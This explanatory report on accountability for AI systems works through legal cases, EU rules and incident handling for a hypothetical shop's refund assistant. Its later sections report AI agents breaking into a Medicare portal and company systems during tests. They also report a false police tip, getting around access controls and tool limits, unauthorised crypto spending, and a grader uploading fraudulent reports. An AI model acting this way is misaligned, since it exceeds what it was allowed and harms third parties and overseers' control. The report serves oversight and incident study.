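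Her cases include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. At Three Mile Island, a valve stuck open while a light on the control panel suggested that it had closed. The light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close. On the Air France flight, ice blocked the speed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots had a little over four minutes to work out what was happening before the aircraft hit the sea. In both cases the operators made serious mistakes, but the people who designed the equipment and the training had helped create the situation.

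Memex also mentions the safety driver of an Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, but not the company. Federal investigators found that the driver had been looking at a phone, but they also criticised Uber for doing too little to keep its drivers attentive. Drivers predictably become inattentive when a car drives itself nearly all the time.

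A company can create a moral crumple zone without meaning to. The abstract of Elish's talk in *Madeleine Elish on 'Moral Crumple Zones'* (University of Miami School of Law) describes the common assurance that a "human in the loop" can always overrule the machine. In practice, control is spread among many people, and the person in the loop may have very little of it.

Her argument implies that people can be blamed for a decision only if they had the information to judge it, the time to do so and the authority to change it. A clerk who sees only the assistant's summary, has one minute per case and needs a manager's permission to reject a refund lacks all three. If that clerk approves a payment to a thief, the manager who arranged the work should be held responsible. This is a practical concern, because reviewers in experiments miss many errors.

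Under this condition, a manager could avoid blame by never opening the error reports, so the shop has to make reading them part of somebody's job. The condition also applies only to individuals, so the company owes the customer a valid refund whether or not any employee is to blame.

### A cancelled alert in Baltimore County

On the evening of October 20, 2025, Taki Allen, a 16-year-old student, was sitting with teammates outside Kenwood High School in Baltimore County, Maryland. He had been eating crisps after football practice. Omnilert, an AI system that searches school camera images for guns, raised an alert about him.

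Baltimore County Public Schools' *October 28, 2025 Staff and Community Update* (2025) gives this timeline:

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 7:04 p.m. | Omnilert sends the alert |
| 7:05–7:06 p.m. | Two school safety officials and a police department official review it and cancel it |
| 7:17 p.m. | The principal reports the alert to the school's police officer, who calls the local precinct |
| 7:23 p.m. | The first officer arrives, expecting a suspicious person with a weapon |

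Allen told the television station WMAR that about eight police cars came. Officers pointed guns at him, ordered him to his knees and handcuffed him, according to WMAR's *State officials say AI system didn't discriminate based on color*.

The reviewers had done their job quickly and correctly. Under the school system's procedure, only trained safety staff could validate or cancel an alert, and other staff received notifications only for information. But nothing prevented the principal from acting on a notification.

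Maryland's Inspector General for Education investigated, and The Baltimore Banner describes the report in detail. The principal opened the alert as a text message, followed a link to the video and paused it to enlarge the image. Zooming in on a phone could make someone miss the cancellation, which came as another text. The principal also tried to contact safety staff, and noticed the cancellation only after police said they had cleared the grounds. Fifteen people, including ten from the police department, had received the notification.

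The principal deserves some of the blame, but the people who designed the procedure deserve more. Eleven minutes passed between the cancellation and the call, and Bureau of AI's *Canceled AI Gun Alert Still Brought Armed Police* says the principal's message reportedly described the object as "maybe not" a gun. That doubt was a good reason to keep trying to reach the reviewers. But the designers let a cancelled alert look much like an active one and gave it to people who had no part in the decision. The school system said it had trained principals in person, but the inspector general couldn't confirm this because there were no attendance logs.

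The inspector general recommended reviewing how many people receive alerts, replacing the text messages with Omnilert's app so that everyone sees the same display, and training staff and police twice a year. The school system accepted the recommendations. Training is probably the weakest of the three, since it depends on someone remembering a procedure while believing that a student has a gun. It would be safer if cancelling an alert also changed the original message and if dispatchers had to check an alert's status before sending officers. *Omnilert*, a page by the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, whose lawyers now represent the students, recommends this dispatcher check and automatic logging of cancellations in the dispatch system.

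A binding cancellation is risky because the reviewers could be wrong. Fewer than 1% of the thousands of alerts since 2023 required a call to the police, but one missed gun could be far worse than many false alarms. The lawyers' page suggests that designated reviewers should have to agree before anyone overrides a cancellation. That seems reasonable for someone who has only seen the alert, but a principal who sees a gun in the corridor should call the police at once.

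The inspector general's report found no evidence of racial bias, noting that the software responds to objects and movement without considering race. Allen is Black, and his grandfather still believes race played a part. The report's reasoning doesn't rule this out, since software that doesn't use race as an input can still make more mistakes about some groups than others. Settling the question would require comparing false alarm rates across racial groups.

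On November 17, 2026, Allen and three other students sued Omnilert, the county, the school board and several officials. They allege, among other things, that Omnilert's human reviewers missed the error before passing the alert on. They want damages and an order barring the county and its schools from using the system until proper procedures are in place. No court has ruled on these claims. Michele Gilman, a law professor quoted in *A Maryland lawsuit tests whether AI gun detection companies can be held liable* (Eberhart, 2026), says the students must prove a direct link between the product and the harm. She adds that what the school and police did later doesn't "necessarily erase" the company's negligence.

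The shop could make the same mistake with refunds. If a clerk tries to stop a suspicious refund by messaging colleagues, one of them may miss the message and approve the refund. The clerk has to cancel it in the payment system so that nobody can approve it.

### A company and its chatbot

Courts have begun to divide responsibility between people, companies and AI systems, and Air Canada's case is the easiest for the shop to learn from. In November 2022, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot answered that passengers could apply for the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, even if they had already travelled. It linked to a page with the correct rule, which didn't allow applications after the trip.

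An Air Canada employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", but the airline still refused the refund, and the customer had to go to a tribunal to get the money. The shop's clerk needs the authority to pay customers, because an apology alone is of little use to them.

In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims case before British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, the airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers took this as a claim that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, and called it "a remarkable submission". He ruled that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that customers had no duty to check one part of the site against another. He ordered Air Canada to pay C$650.88 in damages, which came to C$812.02 with interest and fees.

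Rivers found Air Canada negligent because it hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate. That is narrower than the rule people often cite the case for, that a company is bound by whatever its chatbot promises. The airline also mentioned contract terms that might have protected it but didn't supply them, so he didn't have to decide whether they would have worked. The tribunal's decisions also don't bind other courts. Still, a shop would be unwise to rely on these limits, especially if it doesn't test its assistant.

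### When a score becomes a decision

A company can also try to avoid responsibility by saying that its software only gives advice. The Court of Justice of the European Union considered this argument in 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA gave her a poor score. She asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and it disclosed only the general method. It argued that the bank had made the decision.

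The court ruled that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, SCHUFA could refuse to explain the score to the customer because it hadn't made the decision, and the bank couldn't explain it because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

The ruling still stands, and the court built on it in February 2025 in a case about the credit company Dun & Bradstreet Austria. It held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind such a decision, so giving them a complicated formula isn't enough. The case began with a phone contract costing €10 a month, which suggests that these rules can apply even when the sum is small.

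Suppose the shop buys a fraud score from another company, and its clerks refuse every refund with a score above 80. The clerks formally make the decision, but by the court's reasoning the score itself may count as the decision. Even apart from the law, if clerks almost never depart from the score, the shop should find out whether the score is nearly always right or the clerks have stopped checking it.

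### Vendors and employers

In the United States, a similar dispute over hiring software is still unresolved. Derek Mobley sued Workday, which sells employers software for handling job applications, claiming its AI tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Four other plaintiffs over 40 joined him. They say they applied for hundreds of jobs through Workday and that employers rejected them almost every time without an interview, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification*.

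In 2024 Judge Rita Lin allowed the case against Workday to proceed on the theory that the company was the employers' agent, meaning that it acted on their behalf. The plaintiffs argued that employers had handed Workday part of their hiring. The age claim rests on disparate impact, under which a practice can be unlawful if it harms one group more than others, even if no one intended to discriminate (Holland & Knight, 2025).

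In May 2025 Lin let applicants aged 40 and over join the age claim as a group. Mobley had to meet only a "low bar", according to Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* (2025), so the ruling was not a finding against Workday, though news reports sometimes treat it as one. It was the first of two steps. In the second, after both sides have gathered evidence, the court looks much more closely at whether the claims belong together, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2025). In June 2026 a judge also allowed claims under California law, partly because Workday has its headquarters there, according to Law360's *Workday Can't Knock Calif. Law Claims Out Of AI Bias Suit*.

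The case has reached the second step. On November 10, 2026, Workday asked Lin to break up the group, which more than 15,000 people have joined, and to reject wider classes that could include millions. Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action*, 2026). It says that two different companies built the three features at issue, each customer chooses whether to turn them on, and there is no evidence that its AI scored the people in the group. The hearing is due on March 9, 2027, according to *AI Hiring Bias Case Targets 15,000 Workday Claims* (Mills, 2026).

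Workday's point about its customers has merit, because an employer that sets a tool to hide everyone below a certain score has made an important choice. But the employer may have no way to discover that the scores are biased, while Workday can compare results across more than 11,500 organisations. It makes sense to hold each company responsible for what it controls. Otherwise the vendor can blame its customer, who can blame the software. Mills reports that Connecticut has barred employers from using AI as a defence against discrimination claims since October 2026.

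### The driver and the car maker

A jury in Miami has made the clearest division of blame so far. In April 2019, George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, in Key Largo, Florida. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 miles per hour (Insurance Journal, 2026). The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and badly injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

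In August 2025 the jury assigned 33% of the blame to Tesla and the rest to McGee, who had already settled with the plaintiffs. Autoblog's *Tesla Fails to Overturn $243 Million Verdict in Fatal Autopilot Crash* reports that the jury thought Tesla's design and rollout of Autopilot had helped make drivers inattentive. Tesla's share of the compensation was $42.6 million, and the jury added $200 million in punitive damages.

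Tesla had argued that McGee was at fault and had been pressing the accelerator, which overrode the car's cruise control. The jury evidently agreed that he was mostly at fault, but didn't think this cleared Tesla. This is close to what would follow from Elish's argument. McGee had the authority to brake and could have watched the road, so he wasn't merely a crumple zone. But Tesla could have foreseen that drivers who trusted Autopilot would look away.

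An appeals court may still overturn or reduce the verdict. Judge Beth Bloom upheld it in February 2026, and Tesla appealed. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. The Chamber, a business lobby, objects that the verdict would oblige car makers to add features that aren't standard in the industry. Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the appeals court to throw out the judgment or at least limit the punitive damages to three times the compensation, according to Electrek's *Florida AG asks court to erase Tesla’s $243M Autopilot crash verdict*. Based on Tesla's share of the compensation, that limit would reduce the punitive damages from $200 million to about $128 million.

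Warning staff to check everything may not protect the company that designed their work. If the shop's screen makes "approve" the easy choice and its targets reward speed, the clerk who approves a wrong decision is only partly to blame.

### The rules in force

European law covers all three roles, though no single law covers them together.

| Rule | Main requirement | When it applies |
|---|---|---|
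| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | Limits decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that software makes alone | Since May 2018 |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Developers of high-risk systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively | December 2, 2027, or August 2, 2028 |
| AI Act, Article 26 | Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority | The same dates |
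| Revised Product Liability Directive | Makers of software and AI systems must pay for certain harm from defects, even without negligence | Products put on the market after December 9, 2026 |

Article 22 allows a company to use automated decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on the person's explicit consent. A company that relies on a contract or consent must let people obtain human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Under guidance from European data protection authorities, the reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, so a decision still falls under Article 22 if a clerk approves everything without checking it.

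A refusal to refund £25 probably isn't significant enough for Article 22, but closing an account that holds £2,000 in credit might be. If the shop operates in Britain, it has more freedom, because the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets companies automate most significant decisions, provided they tell people and let them contest the outcome and reach a human. Stricter limits remain for sensitive information such as health data.

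The AI Act's requirements come closest to the condition that Elish's argument implies. Under Article 14, the people overseeing a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, watch for automation bias, disregard or reverse its output, and stop the system. For certain biometric systems, two people must confirm a match before anyone acts on it. Article 26 adds that overseers must have training, authority and "necessary support". Time per case is what a busy company is most likely to cut, but neither article sets a minimum, so a deployer could comply on paper while giving a well-trained clerk 600 cases a day.

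"High-risk" uses include recruitment and credit scoring, so the category would cover software like Workday's and SCHUFA's if employers and lenders use it in the EU. A refund assistant probably isn't high-risk. The rules for high-risk uses were due in August 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them to December 2027. Rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, will follow in August 2028. Medsker and Virmani call this a "regulatory retreat" and note that the EU has also withdrawn its proposed AI Liability Directive, which would have made it easier to sue over negligent use of AI.

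The Product Liability Directive, which takes effect within days, partly fills that gap. It treats software as a product, so an injured person has to prove that a defect caused the harm, but not that the maker was careless. If the technology makes this excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or its link to the harm. The maker can't reduce what it owes the victim by pointing out that someone else contributed, as Tesla did with its driver, though it may be able to recover some of the money from that person later. This is probably the most important change for companies that sell AI systems in Europe.

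The directive will do little for the shop's customers because it covers death, injury, damage to property and the loss of private data, but not purely financial loss. A customer who doesn't get a £30 refund has to rely on consumer and contract law, where the claim is against the shop.

### Who answers for a refund

The shop can now write down who holds each role. Every entry should name a job that one person holds, with a deputy for holidays, because members of a committee can easily each assume that another is dealing with the problem. The person with authority to change a decision must be able to do so in the software, without first asking the manager whose figures would suffer from the change.

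The clerks need protection from blame for failures they had little control over. A clerk is responsible for a refund they reviewed only if the screen showed the full case and they had the agreed time to review it. If the head of support doubles the queue, the head of support is responsible for the extra mistakes. Nobody should be punished for pressing the off switch in good faith, because a clerk who fears blame for a false alarm may wait too long.

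| Decision | Who makes it | Who can change it | Who answers for it inside the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paying a refund within the caps | The assistant | A clerk, during the two-hour hold | Head of support |
| Refusing a refund | The assistant | An appeals clerk, who can pay up to £60 without permission | Head of complaints |
| Paying or refusing a refund sent for review | A clerk | A senior clerk | The clerk, if the conditions above held; otherwise the head of support |
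| Making a bulk refund above £20,000 | Two employees together | Finance director, before the money leaves | Finance director |
| Setting the refund rules and caps | Heads of fraud and complaints | Chief executive, in writing | Whoever made the final choice |
| Releasing a new version | Head of engineering, after the launch gate | Head of fraud or head of complaints, who can stop it | Head of engineering, or the chief executive after overruling a stop |
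| Stopping all refunds | Any employee on duty | Head of fraud, who decides when to restart | Head of fraud |

The shop is responsible to the customer for every row in the table. The company that developed the model isn't listed because the customer has no contract with it. If a fault in the model causes losses, the shop can try to recover them from the developer, but the contract between them often limits what the developer has to pay, so the shop should check that limit before letting the assistant handle any money.

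## Handling and reporting incidents

With these roles settled, the shop can plan what each person does when something goes wrong. Suppose its order-lookup tool has a bug that appears only under heavy traffic. When two customers write at the same moment, the tool sometimes returns the wrong order, and the assistant gives one customer the other's name and address. After a sale begins on Saturday at 8 p.m., this happens about four times an hour. The first complaint arrives on Monday at 9:40 a.m.

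### Who does what

| Step | Who acts | Delay to measure |
|---|---|---|
| Detect the fault | Any clerk, customer or alarm; the head of support opens an incident | From the first harm to the first notice |
| Contain it | The engineer on duty | From notice to the last harm |
| Preserve the logs | A second engineer, before anyone starts a repair | From notice to a saved copy |
| Tell those affected | Head of complaints | From notice to the first message |
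| Find the causes | An engineer who didn't build the tool | From notice to a full list of cases |
| Repair the fault | Whoever owns the faulty part | From notice to a tested fix |
| Add a test | Head of engineering | From the fix to the test's first run |

The engineer on duty can act before knowing the cause. At 10:25 the engineer turns off order lookups, while the assistant keeps answering general questions. Meanwhile, a colleague copies the logs and suspends their scheduled deletion, because a restart or repair can destroy evidence. The Replit deletion showed that an assistant's own account can't replace the logs.

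The head of complaints writes to both customers in each pair, because one has lost some privacy and the other has an address to delete. Sometimes the person harmed never used the product. In August 2026 the Australian Signals Directorate (2026), a government security agency, issued a notice about an AI assistant that had booked gym classes for its user. The assistant had also removed another customer from a waiting list and couldn't reverse this. The user might have seen a report of what the assistant did, but the other customer would not have.

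The bug passed the launch gate because the test with planted addresses sent one message at a time. The new test sends 500 pairs of messages at the same instant. The engineers should run it on the faulty version first, because if that version passes, the test doesn't detect the bug.

### The delay that does the most damage

The shop took 37 hours and 40 minutes to notice the leaks and 45 minutes to stop them. About 151 leaks happened before the complaint and three after it. Halving the response time would have prevented one or two leaks, while halving the detection time would have prevented about 75.

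Anthropic had a similar incident in the spring of 2026. A few contractors at data-labelling companies had exploited a flaw to use its models outside their assigned work. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the flaw stayed open for several weeks, until an outsider alerted the company. Anthropic then contained the problem within 90 minutes. That response was fast, but a company that measures only response time leaves out the weeks before detection, when most of the harm can happen.

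### A Medicare portal and a murder tip

Two other cases from 2026 show how long detection can take even at companies with far more engineers than the shop. In both, the company was running the model only internally, so there were no customers to complain.

In the first incident, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was asked to research medical spending. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), the agent tried and failed to get non-public data from one Australian health agency. On June 19 it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records.

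In the second incident, Anthropic's model Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on random web pages. On July 18 it reached a Philadelphia police page about an unsolved murder and submitted a tip saying that it recalled "seeing someone matching the description", though the page contained no description. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions ruled out logging in, making purchases and several other actions, but not submitting forms. A block on all form submissions would have stopped the tip despite this gap in the instructions.

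The tip did little harm. According to Fortune's *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), police later found it in the site's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had gone no further.

| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police site |
|---|---|---|
| Event | June 19 | July 18 |
| The company finds it | By August 12, within 54 days | September 28, after 72 days |
| The company tells the agency | September 10, at least 29 days later | October 7, 9 days later |
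| The public learns of it | By September 24 | October 9 |
| Total from event to notification | 83 days | 81 days |

Anthropic's report dates the notification to October 8, but CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms the earlier date. The police called the "two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident" unacceptable, though the delay was closer to three months.

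The two delays were almost the same length but had different causes. Anthropic's came mostly from failing to detect the tip, and better monitoring could shorten that kind of delay. OpenAI had documented the breach at least four weeks before it told the Australians. It may have spent some of that time checking what the agent had done, since it was reviewing billions of runs, but it could have sent a short warning first. The flaw in the portal was apparently still there when Australian staff checked in September, so anyone else could have used it in the meantime.

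The warning also has to reach somebody who will act on it. OpenAI emailed a warning about a "security vulnerability" at 2:42 a.m. to an address for tips from the public. Staff at Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, found the email almost 36 hours later and confirmed the flaw the following Tuesday. The prime minister's office heard nine days after the email was sent. Coker (2026), in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*, reported the government's public disclosure on September 24. Kobie (2026), in *Australian prime minister says it took ‘way too long’*, reported Prime Minister Anthony Albanese's complaint that OpenAI had taken far too long. His government was responsible for some of the later delay, though OpenAI could have avoided much of it with a phone call.

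The shop should keep emergency phone numbers for its payment provider and other suppliers, and count a warning as delivered only when someone has replied. It should also check how long it keeps its logs. Both companies eventually had records to examine, but a shop that deletes its logs after 60 days would have no record left of a fault that took 72 days to find.

### Finding the other cases

A company that learns of one incident has to find out whether there are more. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under evaluation had broken into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The disclosure prompted Anthropic to check its own cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that Anthropic reviewed more than 141,000 of them. It found three break-ins at real companies. A misunderstanding with an outside testing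 partner had left the models connected to the internet, and neither Anthropic nor the companies had noticed the break-ins, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026).

The first search missed some records. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the company had used an AI agent to choose which transcripts to scan, because there were so many and it wanted to publish quickly. In August, while gathering records for the independent evaluator METR, staff found another set of tests with internet access. During those tests there had been a fourth break-in, in January.

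Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. Software flagged 9.2 million that showed signs of internet access, such as web addresses, for Claude to review. The review found the same four break-ins and nothing else as serious. Claude may have missed some cases, but finding the four already known was a useful check on the search.

It was reasonable for Anthropic to publish the first three cases before the wider search, as long as it corrected the account afterwards. The shop can likewise write on Monday afternoon to the customers it knows about. By Wednesday, software has compared every address in the assistant's replies with that of the logged-in customer, and the shop can write to the other affected customers.

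### Repairing more than the obvious fault

By October 16, OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents. In *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents*, Forlini (2026) describes one in which a model got around a government website's access controls and downloaded 24 years of hospital bed data. An automatic grading model marked some of its resulting answers right and others wrong. If OpenAI had only blocked the website, the grader would still have sometimes rewarded breaking in, and training could have made such behaviour more common.

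OpenAI also blocked models from the live internet during training and evaluation, improved its grading and extended its monitoring to all training and evaluation. In *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026), Kai Chen, a research lead at OpenAI, attributes the incidents to both weak security controls and models that had improved faster than expected. Many security experts put more weight on the controls, and think basic ones could have prevented many of these incidents. This is plausible, since a model without internet access can't submit a form on a website.

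Anthropic also suspended live internet access for its internal evaluations. It had earlier built a classifier to detect models trying to escape a test or unexpectedly getting online. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* says the classifier blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. After the October cases, the company built further tools, which blocked every case in its report when tested. Testing on known cases is the right first step, but it gives little evidence of how the tools would handle new ones.

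### Reading a list of incidents

Most of OpenAI's 19 cases happened in May or June, and the company found or disclosed them months later. The four it added in mid-October all dated from June, and OpenAI didn't learn of three of them until August or September. In one of these, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet and spent money from it without permission. In the latest case, on October 6, a model working as a grader tried to upload fraudulent reports. OpenAI published that case within ten days.

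A list published in mid-October can include an October case only if OpenAI found it quickly, so the list is not good evidence that the company had become much faster. If another model misbehaved on October 6 and OpenAI takes 80 days to notice, the case will come to light around Christmas. A fair comparison would require waiting until the spring and then checking what share of each month's known cases OpenAI had found within 30 days.

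Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9, is harder to count from because it gives examples. It sorts them into four groups:

- Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server.
- It submitted sensitive forms on real websites.
- It got around restrictions to reach data that required a fee or an access token.
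- It used link-shortening services to avoid limits on its own web tool.

Anthropic calls the real-world impact minimal. It doesn't name the organisations involved, partly at their request and partly to avoid exposing weaknesses in their systems. Outsiders therefore have to rely heavily on Anthropic's judgement of how serious the cases were.

### What incident counts can show

The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, recorded 233 incidents in 2024 and 362 in 2025, according to Stanford University's 2026 AI Index. That is a rise of 55%, but the count depends on three things:

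**recorded incidents = uses of AI × incidents per use × share of incidents recorded**

The rise in recorded incidents doesn't show whether AI became safer or more dangerous in 2025, because nobody has good figures for total use or for the share of incidents that get recorded. Assuming that share stayed the same, incidents per use fell by 22% if use doubled, but rose by 29% if use grew by only 20%. If journalists became more interested in AI failures, incidents per use may not have changed at all.

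Incident counts by company can be misleading. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* includes 24 incidents that an AI agent found by searching public documents, 21 from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. These numbers mainly reflect which companies publish detailed reports. They don't show that Anthropic's agents misbehaved seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that other companies' agents never did.

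What counts as one incident also varies. The OECD's *AI Chatbots Increasingly Disobey Instructions and Cause Real-World Harm* (2026), an entry in a monitor that labels news stories automatically, covers hundreds of cases of AI systems disobeying instructions, while the Philadelphia tip was a single form.

Collections like these are still useful for learning how products fail. A single report of a leaked address is enough reason for the shop to test for leaks, even if they are rare. A count also gives a minimum, since a company that has published 19 real cases has had at least that many.

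The shop can learn more from its own figures because it knows how many conversations it handles. Suppose clerks report 12 incidents in March and 30 in April, with six million conversations in each month. If the shop added a "report" button to their screens on April 1, the increase may be due to easier reporting rather than a worse assistant. An automatic check that compares addresses in every reply with the customer's login works the same way each month, so it gives a fairer comparison for mismatched addresses.

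### What the law requires

| Rule | Who must report | What they must report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Developers of models that took more than 10²⁶ computing operations to train | "Critical safety incidents" | 15 days, or 24 hours if people are in imminent danger |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Large developers of such models, with annual revenue above $500 million | Critical safety incidents | 72 hours |
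| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Developers of the most capable models | Serious cybersecurity breaches and serious harm | 5 days for a breach, 15 for most serious harm |
| GDPR | Any organisation responsible for the personal data | Breaches of personal data, unless a risk to people is unlikely | 72 hours |

The shop doesn't develop large models, so only the last rule applies to its leak. It has until Thursday morning to tell the data protection authority. If the leak puts customers at high risk, the shop must also tell them without undue delay.

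California defines a critical safety incident narrowly. It covers harm from a catastrophic risk, and deaths or injuries after someone steals or tampers with a model or its developer loses control of it. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially raises the risk of catastrophe. Neither the Medicare breach nor the murder tip obviously fits. Tyler Johnston, founder of the watchdog the Midas Project, told Fortune (2026) that the American transparency laws passed so far "wouldn't actually cover" OpenAI's recent incidents. Europe has a similar gap, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks*. When OpenAI's agents filled a dormant wiki with their posts, the incident didn't clearly fit any category in the EU code.

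These deadlines also start only when the company learns of the incident. If a 72-hour rule had covered both cases, OpenAI would have had to tell the Australians about 57 days after the breach instead of 83. In Philadelphia, the wait would have fallen only from 81 days to 75. A company that rarely checks its logs can meet every deadline because it learns of few incidents. Lawmakers who want faster warnings would have to require monitoring as well as reporting.

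OpenAI introduced a disclosure procedure in September. It covers unauthorised actions, attempts to evade oversight and unapproved coordination between AI systems, as Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI reveals six new cases of AI misbehavior, vows transparency* explains. Any employee can flag a case. OpenAI promises to publish a case within six business days if it is ready for disclosure, or within 12 if it needs a minor investigation. Complex cases involving third parties generally go on a slower track with no such deadline. The Medicare breach would probably have been such a case, so the new procedure might not have made it public any sooner.

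### Does publicity discourage candour?

The best argument for public disclosure is that it can lead other companies to find their own incidents. In July, Anthropic found its first three break-ins because OpenAI had disclosed its own, and the affected companies learned about them as a result. A confidential report to a regulator might not have had this effect.

But disclosure also brings political and legal scrutiny. After Anthropic's announcement, US congressman Greg Casar sent the company questions and asked for its logs. In a second letter, Casar (2026) complained that it had not released the logs or fully answered most of the questions. California's attorney general is reportedly investigating the Hugging Face break-in, and 15 states have demanded that evidence about it be kept. A company lawyer who sees this might advise engineers to write less down or to stop searching old records. That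 would make incidents harder to notice and their causes harder to find, but it wouldn't reduce the number of incidents.

So far, there is little sign of this at the two companies. Both continued to publish cases in September and October, and IT Pro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents did more than first thought* describes their admissions that earlier incidents had gone further than first reported. They may have decided that silence was riskier. According to Bot Mutiny, Google's Gemini model guessed its way into three companies' websites during a test in May, and Google didn't disclose this until the Wall Street Journal approached it. OpenAI and Anthropic are also under intense public attention, so their behavior is poor evidence of how a smaller firm would act.

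To encourage reporting, the US lets pilots report their own mistakes to NASA in confidence, and the aviation regulator generally waives penalties for unintentional violations that they report within ten days. California's AI law provides some of the same confidentiality by exempting incident reports from public records requests. From 2027, the state will publish anonymised summaries of the reports each year.

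Yearly summaries would be too slow and probably too vague to prompt a search like Anthropic's. It would be better for companies to give the full logs to a regulator in confidence and quickly publish a short notice that explains what the model did, how the company found out and what others should look for. The notice needn't name the victim. Penalties should fall mainly on companies that hide an incident or report it late, because penalizing companies for reporting gives them a reason not to look for incidents.

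An outsider also needs to check some of the logs, since a company can leave out its worst cases. Conrad Stosz of the AI oversight lab Transluce, quoted by Bot Mutiny, welcomed Anthropic's October disclosure but said it showed the need for independent verification. Staff found Anthropic's fourth break-in while preparing records for an outside evaluator, which supports his point.

The shop has less to fear from publicity and can start by telling its suppliers about the incident. If it bought the order-lookup tool from another company, other shops that use the tool probably have the same bug. It should tell the supplier on Monday morning, without waiting for its own engineers to find the cause.

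## Measuring user trust and letting the product do more

Suppose the shop fixes its order lookup and then goes three months without a serious incident. Customers give the assistant high ratings, clerks approve 95% of the refunds it proposes, and the manager wants to let it pay refunds without approval. The ratings and approvals suggest that people trust the assistant, but not that it deserves their trust or would still deserve it if it could pay refunds on its own.

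### What people say and what they do

Stated trust is how much people say they trust a product. Researchers measure it with surveys, often on a scale from 1 to 5. Reliance is how much people act on what the product tells them. A team can measure it by counting how often users accept a suggestion or, when the answer is a number, by calculating the weight they give to advice:

**weight on advice = (final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)**

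If a clerk thinks a customer should get £20, the assistant suggests £30 and the clerk settles on £25, the weight is 0.5.

To measure calibrated trust, the team also has to know which outputs were wrong. It can then compare how often people follow correct outputs with how often they follow wrong ones. Suppose two clerks each review 1,000 proposed refunds, of which 100 are wrong:

| | Approves correct proposals | Approves wrong proposals | Approves overall | Wrong refunds let through |
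|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 95% | 95% | 95% | 95 |
| Ben | 95% | 40% | 89.5% | 40 |

Anna relies on the assistant more, but Ben's trust is much better calibrated. The manager's 95% figure could come from a team of people like Anna, whose approvals don't indicate which refunds are right.

The shop can test its clerks with planted errors, but it shouldn't give customers false answers on purpose. It can look at past mistakes instead. If the assistant once told 400 customers that they had 60 days to return a kettle, the shop can check what share of them tried to return it after the real limit of 30 days, and compare that with the share among customers who got the right answer.

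### Developers who use tools they distrust

Stated trust and reliance can move in opposite directions. In a survey of more than 49,000 software developers, summarised in Stack Overflow's *Developers remain willing but reluctant to use AI* (2025), use of AI tools rose while trust in their output fell. According to The Decoder's *Developers rely on AI tools more than ever but trust is slipping*, 84% used the tools or planned to, up from 76% a year earlier, and 47% used them daily.

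Developers' answers about AI tools depended heavily on the question. ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026) reports that 46% distrusted the tools' accuracy and 33% trusted it, including 3% who trusted it highly, but 60% had a favourable view of the tools in general. It also reports another Stack Overflow figure, which puts trust in accuracy at 29%, down from 40%. The 29% and 33% presumably come from different groups or calculations, so comparing either with an earlier survey would be a mistake without checking how Stack Overflow produced both.

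Using a tool without trusting it can be sensible. Two-thirds of the developers complained of answers that were "almost right, but not quite", and a programmer who expects such answers can test the code before using it. The survey doesn't show how many did, and the tools have improved a great deal since it was done in 2025. A customer at the shop who distrusts a delivery date can't test it in the same way.

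### How experienced users supervise an agent

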